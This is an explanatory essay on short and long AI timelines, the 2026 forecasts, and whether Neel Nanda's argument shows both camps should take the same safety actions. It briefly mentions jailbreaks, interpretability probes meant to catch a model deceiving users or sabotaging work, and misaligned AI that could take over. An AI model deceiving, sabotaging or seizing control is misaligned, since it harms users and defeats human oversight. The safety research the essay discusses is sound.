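# Short and Long AI Timelines: Do They Justify the Same Safety Actions?

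## What are short and long timelines, and what do forecasters now expect?

An AI timeline is a forecast of when artificial intelligence will reach a stated level of ability, usually artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do nearly all intellectual work at least as well as skilled people. Short timelines put AGI within a few years, and long timelines put it a decade or more away. The difference seems to matter a great deal to people who work on AI safety, the effort to keep advanced AI from causing serious harm. A research program that needs ten years to produce results would be of little use to someone who expects AGI in 2028, while someone who expects it in 2045 could train a generation of researchers first.

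Neel Nanda, an AI safety researcher, has argued that much of this disagreement doesn't affect what people should do, because any step justified by a 10 to 20 percent chance of AGI soon is still justified for people who expect it later. Judging that argument requires knowing which event each forecast is about and how likely people on each side think that event is in the next few years.

### AGI, transformative AI and the automation of AI research

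Forecasters set different thresholds for AGI. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) requires a commercial system to outperform a professional at the 90th percentile in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90 percent of the useful tasks, at no more than five times the cost of the human labor. The blogger Scott Alexander, in Astral Codex Ten's *My AI Opinions*, requires only that AI be intelligent enough to do 90 percent of knowledge-work jobs. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, uses Top-Expert-Dominating AI, which Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) describe in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* as AI better than top human experts at virtually all tasks.

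The vagueness has become more of a problem as AI has improved. In *Broad Timelines*, a 2026 essay from Forethought, the philosopher Toby Ord compares AGI to a cloud on a mountainside. Hikers in the valley can plan for the stretch inside the cloud, but once the haze thickens around them, they can't agree on where it began. Ord thinks AI has already reached the haze, and mentions a February 2026 *Nature* article arguing that existing systems should count as AGI.

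Transformative AI is AI whose effects are large enough to change the course of society. Ord defines it as AI that is doubling the rate of scientific and technological progress and that could take over the world if it were misaligned (pursuing goals its makers did not intend). Ord prefers this milestone for planning because most plans to make the arrival of AI go well need to produce results before then.

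Full automation of AI research is a narrower milestone, reached when AI systems can do all the research and engineering needed to build better AI. Lifland and colleagues call it the Superhuman AI Researcher, and their test is whether a company would choose automated researchers alone over a team of the world's best human researchers working without AI. An earlier milestone, the Automated Coder, covers only software. The AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) defines it as the point at which an AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI to write software. Forecasters watch these milestones closely because AI that improves AI could bring other AI milestones forward, perhaps by a lot.

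One person can therefore hold a short timeline for one milestone and a long one for another. Ajeya Cotra, who writes about AI forecasting in the newsletter Planned Obsolescence, suspects that many people who do not worry much about extinction from AI expect AGI very soon but large effects on the physical world much later. Cotra illustrates the difference by imagining that in 2028 AI can do all the intellectual work of the scientists and engineers who develop batteries, materials, robots and spacecraft, and asking how many years of progress at the old human pace each calendar year would then bring.

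People who give the same date for AGI may disagree about how quickly it would change the world. On one view, AI that automates its own research becomes vastly superhuman within months, and technologies that would have taken people centuries follow in months or even days. On a more gradual view, the transformation takes years because machines must also take over the physical side of AI production. Many skeptics, as Cotra reads them, expect no such acceleration and think AGI might keep economic growth in rich countries at 2 percent for a while longer or add half a percentage point. Cotra adds that people who name the very earliest dates, a year or two away, tend to be forecasting a milder kind of AGI, which makes the wait between "AGI" and any drastic change look longer.

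Alexander's own forecasts show this separation. Alexander gave even odds of AGI by 2034, and even odds that less than ten years would pass between AI being able to do 90 percent of knowledge-work jobs and actually doing half of them. Regulation accounts for most of the longer delays in this forecast. Alexander's median estimate for the gap between AGI and AI plainly smarter than the greatest human experts in most fields was only four years. So in most of the futures Alexander foresaw, AI surpasses those experts before offices finish adopting human-level AI.

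### What a median leaves out

A careful forecaster treats an AGI timeline as a probability distribution over arrival dates rather than a single predicted year. The distribution assigns some chance to each coming year, with a remainder for "much later or never". The median is the date by which the cumulative probability reaches 50 percent. The near-term probability is the chance that AGI arrives within a stated short period, wherever the median falls.

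Take three invented forecasters. Ana and Carla both have a median six years away, and Ben's is fifteen years away.

| Period from now | Ana (median 6 years) | Ben (median 15 years) | Carla (median 6 years) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Years 1–3 | 20% | 15% | 2% |
| Years 4–6 | 30% | 9% | 48% |
| Years 7–15 | 28% | 26% | 45% |
| Later or never | 22% | 50% | 5% |

If a journalist asks for a date, Ana answers "six years" and Ben "fifteen", but their probabilities for the next three years differ by only five percentage points. They disagree mainly about years four to six and about the far future. Carla also answers "six years", although Ana's near-term probability is ten times hers.

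A median forecast puts half the probability on each side of a date, but it doesn't determine how the probability is spread within each half. Someone whose median for AGI is more than three years away could therefore put the chance of AGI within three years anywhere from zero to just under 50 percent.

Ben's numbers need no unusual theory. Suppose AGI had the same chance of arriving in every year in which it had not yet arrived. A median of *m* years would then imply a three-year probability of 1 − 2^(−3/*m*). A median of fifteen years gives 13 percent, close to Ben's 15. A median of six years gives 29 percent, so Ana's lower figure of 20 percent suits someone who thinks a few more years of progress must come first. A forecaster could also have reasons to put extra weight on the early years. Alexander lists a worldwide shortage of computing power around 2028 as something that could slow AI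 down, and anyone who takes that seriously may think that AGI will arrive either before the shortage or much later.

Real forecasts have the same lopsided shape, with a hump in the near future and a long tail. Ord reproduces the distribution that Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project gave in early 2026 for when AI would be at least as good as top experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. The most likely year was 2028, but Kokotajlo gave only a 27 percent chance of arrival by then. The median was 2030, and the middle 80 percent of the distribution ran from 2027 to some time after 2050. Kokotajlo has since moved to much earlier dates, but the example shows how far apart the most likely year and the median can be. The same gap caused confusion about *AI 2027*, a scenario of rapid AI progress that many readers took as a prediction of the year in its title. Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues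 (2025) later added a note that 2027 had been their most likely year and that their medians were somewhat later.

Ord's distribution for the arrival of transformative AI had a median of 2038, and its middle 80 percent ranged from three to 100 years away. Ord recommends that nearly everyone hold similarly broad timelines, giving real weight to both early and late dates.

### How "long" became short

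What counts as a short or long timeline has changed. Helen Toner, an AI policy researcher and former OpenAI board member, described the change in her 2025 essay *'Long' timelines to advanced AI have gotten crazy short*. Before ChatGPT's release in late 2022, people with short timelines argued that there was a real chance of extremely advanced AI within their lifetimes, perhaps in as little as 10 or 20 years, and that preparation should start at once because it could take decades. Their opponents answered that they saw no sign of such AI arriving in, say, the next 30 years, and that people should focus on existing problems such as bias and surveillance. Toner recalls an 8,500-word blog post from 2016 written to defend the claim that advanced AI had a better than 10 percent chance of arriving by 2036.

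By 2025, many of the firmest believers in long timelines were talking about human-level AI in 10 or 20 years, which used to count as a short timeline. Ord cites a graph of forecasts on the prediction site Metaculus in which the average expected wait for AGI fell from about 50 years to about five in only five years. Individual forecasts moved as far. The AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* traces Kokotajlo's median from roughly 2070 in 2018 to 2050 in early 2020, 2030 by November 2020 and 2027 by the end of 2022, though these forecasts were not all for the same milestone.

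Not everyone's timelines shortened. A commenter on Toner's essay objected that long timelines had become short "within people the author knows about in tech circles", and described a room of computational physicists who laughed when asked whether AI might soon replace them and said it would not happen in their lifetimes. The survey figures below give the objection some support, since a panel of AI experts still had a median forecast in the middle of the century in spring 2026.

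As of December 2026, people with short timelines put most of their probability on dates before about 2030, and people with long timelines put most of theirs on dates after about 2036. In essays from 2016 or 2020, both terms referred to dates a decade or two later than these.

### Forecasts in late 2026

Forecasts changed abruptly in November 2026 because of a report by METR, a research organization that measures AI capabilities. METR estimated that Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models, was making AI progress about twice as fast as its historical rate, and guessed that AI accounted for perhaps 80 percent of the acceleration. Lifland and colleagues calculate from this that AI had raised the pace of progress to 1.7 times the historical rate. Three months earlier, in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) had shortened their timelines only slightly. Under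 even their most aggressive model, an acceleration of that size by November had less than a 4 percent chance. Their new estimates for full automation of AI research range from February 2027 to the middle of 2028. They get the earlier date by keeping only the runs of their main model that match METR's estimate, and the later one by extrapolating from how much AI staff say AI speeds up their own work.

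Others revised their forecasts too. The forecasting group Sentinel brought its date for superhuman AI forward by about three years, according to *‘I was seriously wrong’* (Croxton, 2026). *Quickly, There’s No Time* (Mowshowitz, 2026) collects the reactions, including those of people who remained unconvinced. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel recorded several forecasts within two weeks. In *Paul Christiano* (Patel, 2026), he interviewed Christiano, who heads the Alignment Research Center and formerly led alignment work at OpenAI. He defended a forecast of his own in *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement* (Patel, 2026). *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026) brought Kokotajlo together with Ege Erdil, a Google DeepMind researcher well known for expecting long timelines.

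| Forecaster | Date of forecast | Milestone | Forecast | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Futures Project | November 2026 | Full automation of AI research | Likely during 2027, without a substantial deliberate slowdown | Lifland and colleagues |
| AI Futures Project | November 2026 | AI better than top experts at virtually all tasks | 35–65% before 2028 | Lifland and colleagues |
| Paul Christiano | November 2026 | Superintelligence able to overthrow the government | 1 in 3 within a year, without a slowdown | Patel |
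| Sentinel | November 2026 | Superhuman AI | About 2028 (previously 2031) | Croxton |
| Dwarkesh Patel | November 2026 | Superintelligence | By 2030 | Patel |
| Daniel Kokotajlo | November 2026 | Intelligence explosion that yields AI more competent than any human expert | Over 50% before 2029 | Patel |
| Ege Erdil | November 2026 | The same | About 20% before 2029 | Patel |
| Ege Erdil | November 2026 | Full automation | Median 2040 | Patel |
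| Expert panel | April–May 2026 | AGI, on the strict test above | Median 2050, if it comes before 2100 | Forecasting Research Institute |
| Superforecasters | April–May 2026 | The same | Median 2047, if it comes before 2100 | Forecasting Research Institute |

The forecasts in these rows are not all about the same question, and some are conditional. The AI Futures Project's date for automated research and Christiano's one-in-three estimate both assume that nobody deliberately slows AI development. If governments or companies did slow it, and 2027 passed without the predicted progress, that would not show that either forecast was wrong.

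A group's single figure can also combine very different forecasts. Sentinel disclosed in spring 2026 that its five forecasters had medians of 2030, 2030, 2031, 2038 and 2050. One forecaster gave a 10 percent chance of arrival by October 2027, and one had a 90 percent range that extended to "never".

The Forecasting Research Institute's panel looks like an outlier, partly because of the question it was asked. Its members forecast the year when more than half the panel would agree that AGI existed, on the strict definition, assuming this happened before 2100. The median expert gave an 80 percent chance that it would happen by then. Under that assumption, the experts gave a 25 percent chance of AGI by 2039. Without the assumption, their chance is roughly 20 percent, and their chance for the next three years must be lower still. The panel also answered half a year before the November revisions.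 Its experts expected that by the end of 2026 the best AI would complete, with 80 percent reliability, software tasks that take a person about 3.4 hours. METR put one model at just over three hours while the survey was still open. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared forecasts with the previous 18 months of progress and found that nearly all had underestimated it, superforecasters by a lot and AI experts by less.

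Erdil's position is close to Ben's in the invented example. Erdil's median for full automation is 2040, which is fourteen years away and counts as long in 2026, though Ord cites a previous median of 2045 for the full automation of remote work. Erdil still gives substantial weight to the next few years. In the debate, Erdil gave a 10 to 20 percent chance of a "software-only singularity" within three years, in which AI makes AI research so much more efficient that progress explodes without additional hardware. Patel summarizes Erdil's view as about 20 percent before 2029. That is a prominent long-timelines estimate, yet it is at the top of the 10 to 20 percent range from which Nanda's argument starts. It is also higher than the probability defended in 8,500 words in 2016, which was for a date seven years later. Kokotajlo's figure is at least two and a half times as high as Erdil's, but Patel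 reports that the two agreed the difference was not huge, and that at either probability the world needs a plan that makes sense.

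## What is Neel Nanda's argument, and what does it need to be true?

Nanda runs the mechanistic interpretability team at Google DeepMind, which studies the internal workings of AI models to explain their behavior. He discussed timelines with Rob Wiblin in the 80,000 Hours podcast episode *Neel Nanda on leading a Google DeepMind team at 26* (September 2025). Wiblin asked why Nanda thinks people in AI safety are overconfident about the future. Nanda replied that he refuses to give his timelines in public, partly because listeners anchor on prominent people's numbers, and being good at interpretability doesn't make someone good at forecasting. He then gave a reason he considered more important: "I just don't actually think it's that action relevant."

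Nanda finds three possibilities plausible: AGI could arrive incredibly soon, in the next 10 to 20 years, or much later. He sees no reasonable argument for dismissing enough of them to simplify the choice of what to work on. He concludes that people should either do work that is useful in all three cases or prepare for the one with the highest priority, which he takes to be early AGI. Wiblin asked whether this meant operating as if AGI were coming soon, and Nanda only partly agreed. He wanted the AI safety community to divide its effort among a portfolio of projects that suit different arrival dates.

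Nanda would put quite a lot of that portfolio into preparing for early AGI, both because it is "plausible enough to be concerning" and because much of the work still looks good if AGI comes later. He likes the phrase "AGI tomorrow", by which he means trying to ensure that the world would be in an acceptable position if AGI arrived tomorrow. But he thinks it would be a mistake for the community to do only very short-term work. He wants some effort to go to projects that take at least six months to pay off, and some to projects that take at least five years. He said different probabilities might change the exact division, "but probably not that much", and that the community is so far from the best division that the difference hardly affects decisions. He also warned that people should hesitate to burn bridges or destroy the community's credibility on the assumption that AGI will arrive within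 five years.

Nanda gave no number in this exchange. The version of the argument that starts from a 10 to 20 percent chance of early AGI is a reconstruction that makes "plausible" precise, and the premises below are also reconstructed. The reconstruction shifts the subject slightly, from how a whole community should divide its effort to whether any particular action is worth taking.

The alignment researcher John Wentworth reached a similar conclusion for a different reason in *AGI Timelines Are Mostly Not Strategically Relevant To Alignment* (johnswentworth, 2022). He argued that at any given time it would take about 18 months to implement, test and deploy the best available idea for making AI safe, so timelines matter if AI might take off within roughly that period, but it makes little difference whether AGI is 10 or 100 years away. One reader objected that paying engineers to build the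 best current idea into commercial models could be a waste of money if AGI is far off but very important if it is near.

*Enough about AI timelines* supports a similar claim by arguing that an intervention is probably too fragile to be worth pursuing if every small change in the forecasts affects whether it makes sense. Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at Redwood Research, also thinks people pay too much attention to the details of timelines. Nanda's argument differs in how much it depends on a real chance of early AGI, which people can estimate and disagree about.

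### The premises

With numbers added, the argument has four premises:

1. The chance of AGI soon is at least 10 to 20 percent.
2. The stakes are high enough to make certain actions worth taking at that probability.
3. Most people with longer timelines accept a probability that high.
4. The actions cost little, or still help, if AGI comes late.

If early AGI is likely enough and the stakes are high enough, the actions are worth taking, whatever anyone believes. That alone would show that people who think early AGI is very unlikely are mistaken, but not that disagreement about timelines is unimportant. For the two sides to keep their forecasts and still act alike, people with long timelines must also accept that early AGI is likely enough to justify the actions.

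"Soon" needs a date as well, because people who agree on "15 percent soon" may mean very different things. Nanda's middle category begins ten years from now, so for him early AGI presumably means AGI within a decade. Many of the forecasts people quoted in late 2026 were for the next two or three years. If the chance is the same in every year, a 15 percent chance within three years implies a 42 percent chance within ten, and a 15 percent chance within ten years implies only 5 percent within three.

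Whether an action is worth taking at a given probability depends on its cost and on how much good it does in each future. Let *c* be the cost, *S* the benefit if AGI comes soon, *L* the benefit if AGI comes late, and *p* the near-term probability. The expected net value is

*pS* + (1 − *p*)*L* − *c*.

For an action that does more good if AGI comes soon, this is positive when

*p* > (*c* − *L*) / (*S* − *L*).

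The right-hand side is the action's threshold probability. If *L* is greater than *c*, the threshold is below zero, so the action is worth taking whether AGI comes early or late.

The table uses the same formula to calculate the smallest benefit an action must have if AGI comes soon to be worth taking. It covers a 10 and a 20 percent probability that AGI comes soon, and assumes the action costs 1.

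| Value if AGI comes late | Value needed if AGI comes soon, at 10% | Value needed if AGI comes soon, at 20% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (repays its cost) | 1 | 1 |
| 0.5 (repays half its cost) | 5.5 | 3 |
| 0 (useless) | 10 | 5 |
| −2 (does harm worth twice its cost) | 28 | 13 |

For someone who gives early AGI a 10 percent chance, an action that is useless otherwise is worth taking only if it returns at least ten times its cost when AGI does come early. Some people object to basing large decisions on a 10 percent chance at all. For those who don't, the possibility of a global catastrophe is not enough to establish a tenfold return, because high stakes raise *S* only for actions that improve the outcome. For example, a safety project that no AI company would ever use has an *S* of zero, however bad the catastrophe would be.

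### Do people with long timelines accept a 10 percent chance?

Some clearly do. Ege Erdil has a median of 2040 but gives about a 20 percent chance of an intelligence explosion before 2029. Tsvi Benson-Tilsen thinks AI safety work concentrates too much on the next ten years, but in *Do confident short timelines make sense?* he tries to show only that AGI isn't "extremely likely" in that time. Someone could agree and still put the chance at 20 percent, or even 50.

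Other skeptics reject the premise outright. In April 2025 a commenter called Yarrow, writing under *Neel Nanda's Quick takes* (2025) on the Effective Altruism Forum, put the chance of AGI before 2030 at well below 0.1 percent, and thought it less likely than a Green Party victory in the 2028 US presidential election. At 0.1 percent, an action that is useless if AGI comes late would have to be worth a thousand times the effort put into it if AGI came soon. So Nanda's argument gives Yarrow almost no reason to prepare for early AGI. Benjamin Todd found that almost everyone underestimated the following 18 months of progress, which is a reason to doubt so low a figure, but Yarrow and Nanda would still act differently.

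The Forecasting Research Institute's expert panel falls between Erdil and Yarrow. If the chance is the same every year, the panel's estimate of roughly 20 percent by 2039 implies about 15 percent within ten years and 5 percent within three. A typical member would accept the 10 percent premise if "soon" meant within a decade and reject it if "soon" meant before 2030. For those experts, the argument supports preparations that would help at some point in the next ten years much better than an emergency program for the next three.

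Even forecasters with similar, short median timelines can disagree about a particular deadline. In June 2025, two of them did so under titotal's *A deep critique of AI 2027’s bad timeline models* (2025), a physicist's attack on the calculations behind the *AI 2027* scenario. Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project replied that the group's updated models had medians of 2029 and 2030 for a superhuman coder, but gave a chance of roughly 25 to 40 percent by the end of 2027. Peter Wildeford reported a median of 2030 and less than 10 percent for 2027. They may not have meant exactly the same milestone, but an action that had to be useful by the end of 2027 and had a threshold of 15 percent would have been worth taking on Lifland's numbers and not on Wildeford's.

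titotal gave no near-term probability, and recommended plans that would survive extreme uncertainty about AI. Lifland mostly agreed that people should prepare for long timelines too, but pointed out that the chance of AGI by, say, 2030 matters a great deal when weighing one action against another.

*The practical value of flawed models*, a reply to the critique, argues that if nobody knows how AI will develop, nobody can be confident that AGI won't arrive within their lifetime, so extreme uncertainty implies a chance too large to neglect. But a 25-year-old could put the chance of AGI in their lifetime at 60 percent and the chance in the next three years at 1 percent. Uncertainty about the date makes a figure like Yarrow's hard to defend, but it doesn't by itself justify an estimate of 10 percent within a few years.

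### Do the actions still help if AGI comes late?

Nanda's best evidence that they do comes from his own field. In the first part of the interview, also published by 80,000 Hours, he described probes, which are simple statistical tests on the numbers a model computes as it processes a prompt. His team gave a model harmful requests, such as requests for hate speech or help with cybercrime, together with jailbreaks, which are prompts that trick a model into ignoring its rules. The team tested whether a probe could still detect the harmful requests when it had not been trained on that type of jailbreak. It usually could, because the model still represented a request as harmful even while helping with it. Wiblin cited a success rate of 99.9 percent. Nanda called this technically true but less impressive than it sounded, because few people had yet had a chance to try to fool the probes.

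Probes are also cheap enough to run on every query. Nanda stressed that this matters because a monitor that doubled the cost of running Google's Gemini model would double Google's budget for it. A company could try to use probes to catch a model that was deceiving its users or sabotaging its work if AGI came soon, and if AGI came late, it would have used them to catch criminals in the meantime. Such an action has a high *L* and possibly a negative threshold.

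Nanda has since moved more of his team's work in this direction. In *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, Nanda (2025) explained that the team had stopped trying to fully reverse-engineer models and now prefers methods it can test on existing ones. This fits preparing for AGI tomorrow, but it isn't evidence that early AGI should change everyone's research. Nanda had already told 80,000 Hours that the ambitious approach hadn't worked out very well, which would be a reason to drop it on any timeline.

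If a safety method has early benefits because it makes products better, an AI company might develop it anyway, and the researchers who worked on it would have added little. When Wiblin raised this point, Nanda replied that companies aren't that efficient. When a problem becomes urgent, they tend to choose a quick, familiar fix, usually more training data, and have no time to try something less proven. Nanda expects that fix to fail for deception, so he wants alternatives ready beforehand. He also told 80,000 Hours that a company finds it much easier to add a safety feature to a monitoring system it already runs than to build a new system. For both reasons, work on today's models could be worth something whether timelines are short or long, though less than its full commercial value.

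Personal decisions are harder to classify. *The practical value of flawed models* defends people who respond to short timelines by saving less for a few years, delaying having children, or leaving a computer science degree to work on AI safety. It presents all three as reasonable hedges that would do no permanent damage if AGI came late. The student can probably find another way into a career, and most people can rebuild their savings. The example of children is less convincing, because some people who wait a few years will no longer be able to have any.

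Nanda's argument doesn't cover actions that do serious harm if AGI comes late. Nanda warns about one such harm, the loss of credibility. Yarrow predicted that effective altruism, a movement that looks for the most effective ways to do good and has promoted AI safety, would lose credibility by 2030 because it had bet so heavily on early AGI. Suppose a public campaign costs 1 unit and would do 2 units of harm by discrediting its organizers if AGI didn't arrive soon. If the probability of AGI arriving soon is 10 percent, the campaign would have to be worth 28 units in that case to break even. Lifland, whose timelines are much shorter than Yarrow's, also thinks people should mostly avoid actions that would backfire if AGI came late.

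People disagree about how common such actions are. In the comments under Toby Ord's *Broad Timelines* on the forum LessWrong, one person expected that work aimed at short timelines would generally do little harm if timelines turned out to be long. Another replied that AI companies reason the same way. They think AGI could come soon, so a responsible company should get to the forefront and work out how to make it safe, and they then push the forefront forward. The first commenter hadn't meant to include people who work at those companies. But the harm described in the reply is real, because believing AGI will come soon can lead people to do things that bring it closer.

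Haste can also make projects worse. In the discussion of *Whether you have a 5-10 year timeline or a 15-20 year timeline*, one contributor argued that AI governance has become too cautious for a world in which AGI is near. In most fields, it makes sense to wait a couple of years for better founders before starting an organization. When there is less time, bolder plans that are more likely to fail may be better. The contributor conceded that this isn't good advice for everyone. Someone with long timelines would have good reason to wait for better founders.

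### Worth doing, useful or best

People who say that timelines don't affect what anyone should do may mean any of three things. The first is that people with short and long timelines should both expect an action's benefits to outweigh the resources it takes. The second is that the action will turn out to have been worthwhile whenever AGI arrives, so nobody will regret the resources spent on it. The third is that the action is the best use of the available time and money on both views.

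Suppose two actions, A and B, each take effort valued at 1. A might be an emergency plan for one company's next model, and B a general method for monitoring models. A is worth 10 if AGI comes soon and 0.5 if it comes late. B is worth 4 if AGI comes soon and 3 if it comes late. A's threshold probability is (1 − 0.5) / (10 − 0.5), or about 5 percent. B is worth taking at any probability, because its value exceeds that of the effort even if AGI comes late.

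| Near-term probability | Net value of A | Net value of B | Better action |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | −0.5 | 2 | B |
| 15% | 0.925 | 2.15 | B |
| 29% | 2.3 | 2.3 | About equal |
| 60% | 5.2 | 2.6 | A |
| 100% | 9 | 3 | A |

Nanda's argument best supports the conclusion that both actions are worth taking, for someone at 15 percent as well as someone at 60 percent. This includes A, even though A doesn't help in both futures. The person at 15 percent should take A much as a homeowner buys fire insurance, knowing that it will probably turn out to be unnecessary.

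The two people still disagree about which action is better. The ranking reverses at about 29 percent, where 10*p* + 0.5(1 − *p*) equals 4*p* + 3(1 − *p*). Their disagreement doesn't matter if they have enough money for both actions. If they can afford only one, the person at 15 percent should choose B and the person at 60 percent should choose A. Each would lose at least half of the possible net value by choosing the other action.

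A's threshold of 5 percent comes from comparing A with doing nothing. For a researcher who has one year and could spend it on B instead, A is worth choosing only if the chance of early AGI is above 29 percent. If the chance is 10 to 20 percent, A is a good project but not the best one.

Erdil's 20 percent and Daniel Kokotajlo's figure of over 50 percent for the same event before 2029 fall on opposite sides of that line. With these invented values, Erdil would get 1.4 from A and 2.2 from B, while someone at 50 percent would get 4.25 from A and 2.5 from B. The two men could therefore each approve of everything the other did and still choose different actions first.

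Even that disagreement would disappear if A were worth 30 instead of 10 when AGI comes soon, because the ranking would then reverse at about 9 percent and both would choose A first. So when Nanda says his portfolio would hardly change with his probabilities, he is partly making a claim about how much good a unit of effort does if AGI comes soon. Even with the original values, B leads A by less than 0.4 at 25 percent, so a person who moved from 25 to 30 percent would have little reason to abandon a project.

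Real actions differ in timing much as A and B do. Delaney suggests in *What timelines to act on* that policy work inside AI companies can matter on very short timelines and US government policy on nearly all timelines, while building career skills and the AI safety community best suits medium and long ones. *The practical value of flawed models* admits that a student who left university to work on AI safety would be fine if AGI came late, but wouldn't have made the best choice. It goes further on governance, doubting that there is always a good compromise between the best plans for early and late AGI.

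Nanda says the community is far from the best division of its effort. If almost any additional safety work would help, that's a good reason to stop arguing about whether early AGI has a 30 or a 35 percent chance. But it doesn't settle these choices, because people who want to improve the division have to know which kind of work is getting too little effort. Benson-Tilsen thinks plans for AGI within ten years already get too much, while Nanda wants quite a lot of the portfolio to go to early AGI. Even if they agreed that every project in the portfolio is worth doing, they could still want to move the next researcher in opposite directions.

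## Is a 10 to 20 percent chance enough to justify action?

Yarrow Bouchard, whose estimate of well below 0.1 percent would defeat Nanda's argument, also set off a dispute about whether even 10 percent would be enough. In *How I hope the EA community will respond to the AI bubble popping*, posted on the Effective Altruism Forum in December 2025, Yarrow predicted that the boom in AI investment would end in a crash, and hoped that effective altruists would then rethink their belief in early AGI. One commenter agreed that effective altruists expected AGI too soon, but argued that a 10 percent chance of transformative AI this decade still justified the few hundred people and few hundred million dollars a year they devoted to making AI go well.

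### What else the money could do

Another commenter thought this "could be dangerously wrong", because the money might otherwise have gone to nuclear disarmament or better international relations. The defender replied that spending the money on disarmament also carries a loss, because it does nothing about AI in the 10 percent of futures where transformative AI arrives. The defender added that calculating the expected value of each option already accounts for both losses.

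The method is right, but 10 percent is only one of the numbers it needs. The objector named three others: the chance that transformative AI arrives after this decade, the yearly risk of other catastrophes, and how much long-run harm those catastrophes would do compared with one caused by AI.

Later arrival matters because it leaves more time for other catastrophes to happen first. If companies scale up current models enormously this decade and still don't get transformative AI, it may be many decades away. The objector thought someone could reasonably estimate the risk of such catastrophes at 1 to 2 percent a year, and consider a collapse of civilization nearly half as bad as extinction if the survivors would struggle to rebuild.

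Even a 1 percent annual risk of collapse from other catastrophes adds up to almost 10 percent over ten years and 26 percent over thirty. If a collapse is half as bad as extinction, the ten-year risk is as bad as a 4.8 percent chance of extinction. If transformative AI has a 10 percent chance of arriving in those ten years, and a 20 percent chance of killing everyone if it does, the chance of extinction from AI is 2 percent. The other catastrophes are then the bigger threat, but AI safety would still be the better use of a dollar if the dollar removed at least 2.4 times as large a share of the AI risk as it would of the other risks.

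A 10 to 20 percent chance might justify action if few people are working on the problem. The defender claimed that nobody else was doing effective work on it. Someone else doubted that AI was still neglected when so much public and private money was going into it, but most of that money pays people to make AI more capable. Work on other catastrophes has lost funding. A commenter named Denkenberger, who admitted to being biased by ties to one of the affected groups, said that two organizations in that field had shrunk and that several more had moved almost entirely to AI.

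For a rough calculation, suppose AI safety work costs $300 million a year for ten years, and that the same $3 billion could save 600,000 lives elsewhere, at $5,000 each. To match that, the safety work must prevent 600,000 expected deaths among the 8 billion people now alive. The table shows how much it would have to reduce the chance that AGI kills everyone, given that AGI arrives within those ten years.

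| Chance of AGI within ten years | Reduction needed, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| 20% | 0.04 |
| 10% | 0.075 |
| 1% | 0.75 |
| 0.1% | 7.5 |
| 0.01% | 75 |

On these assumptions, 10 percent looks like enough. The work would be justified if it reduced the risk by less than a tenth of a percentage point, which is a modest requirement for several hundred people working for a decade. Anyone who also cares about future generations would require even less. The calculation leaves out any benefit the work would have if AGI came later, but it assumes that the work makes AI safer.

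### Efforts that could make things worse

The objector doubted that a 10 to 20 percent chance always justifies action, and gave three examples of "warlike" strategies: AI researcher and investor Leopold Aschenbrenner's call to race China, a proposal by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang to sabotage countries whose AI development crosses a set line, and Eliezer Yudkowsky's call for airstrikes on data centers. The defender answered that Hendrycks and Yudkowsky were describing where their strategies would lead, and that very little effective altruist money goes to any of these people. The objector rejected that reading of both men. The point about money is more persuasive, since the original claim was about current spending.

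Milder measures can do harm too. A third commenter pointed out that a law pausing AI, even one passed democratically after careful lobbying, would be a mistake if the AI it stopped would never have become dangerous and would have helped medical research and economic growth. The commenter also observed that effective altruists disagree about what would make AI go well. Some gave to a charity that turned into a commercial AI developer, and others gave to lobbyists who want to stop AI development. At least one of these donations was probably a mistake, and both may have been.

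Suppose someone thinks that if AGI came soon, a policy would have a 55 percent chance of helping and a 45 percent chance of doing equally great harm. Its expected benefit is then only a tenth of what it would be if the policy were certain to help. If the policy is useless in other futures, a 10 percent chance of early AGI would justify it only if it offered a hundredfold return when it helped, rather than a tenfold one. If the person's confidence fell below 50 percent, the policy would be a bad idea however likely early AGI was. So a 10 percent chance is a good reason to look for ways to reduce the danger, but each proposal still needs evidence that it would help.

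### The case for a chance below 0.1 percent

Bouchard puts the chance far below 10 percent. In *Even after GPT-4, AI researchers forecasted a 50% chance of…* (2025), Bouchard estimated the chance of AGI before 2033 at significantly less than 0.1 percent. In the December comments, Bouchard's estimate for the next decade was much less than 0.05 percent, and later much less than 0.01 percent.

The main reason is that Bouchard thinks AGI needs discoveries in basic science that few people are funding. Current systems learn inefficiently from data, don't keep learning once they are in use, and generalize poorly to new situations. Bouchard knows of no science that went from having no agreed theory to producing a working technology in only seven years.

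The forecasts Bouchard collected are hard to reconcile with a chance as low as 0.1 percent. In an October 2023 survey, 2,778 AI researchers collectively gave a 10 percent chance that AI would be able to do any task a person can by 2027. In 2022, before ChatGPT was released, superforecasters (people with strong records in forecasting contests) gave AGI a 1 percent chance by 2030. The researchers' figure is at least 100 times Bouchard's and the superforecasters' is at least 10 times, and both are for earlier dates. Bouchard regards all such forecasts as guesses, including the 0.1 percent. But one commenter replied that someone who thinks nobody can forecast AGI shouldn't be so sure it is far away.

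If Bouchard is right, though, much of the case for preparing no longer holds. At a 0.1 percent chance that AGI comes soon, the threshold formula gives a high bar. An action whose benefits are worth half the effort if AGI comes late must produce benefits worth about 500 times the effort if AGI comes soon. Even an action whose benefits are worth 99 percent of the effort in the late case must produce eleven times the effort in the early one. The emergency plan for one company's next model, in the invented example above, fails because it would be worth about 0.51 for effort valued at 1. A campaign that would discredit its organizers if AGI came late would have to produce benefits worth about 3,000 times the effort if AGI came soon. The general monitoring method still passes because its benefits justify the effort even without AGI.

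Real grants are harder to sort. One commenter listed seven recent AI safety grants from Coefficient Giving, a large funder formerly called Open Philanthropy, and asked Bouchard whether they were bad. The grants included new ways to test AI systems for dangerous capabilities, a study of hidden reasoning in language models, and workshops for people entering the field. Bouchard thought very little of this funding made sense as preparation for AGI, but distinguished it from work on ordinary dangers, such as stopping a chatbot from giving risky medical advice. If Bouchard's figure is right, the tests for dangerous capabilities would be worth funding only if they caught enough of these ordinary dangers.

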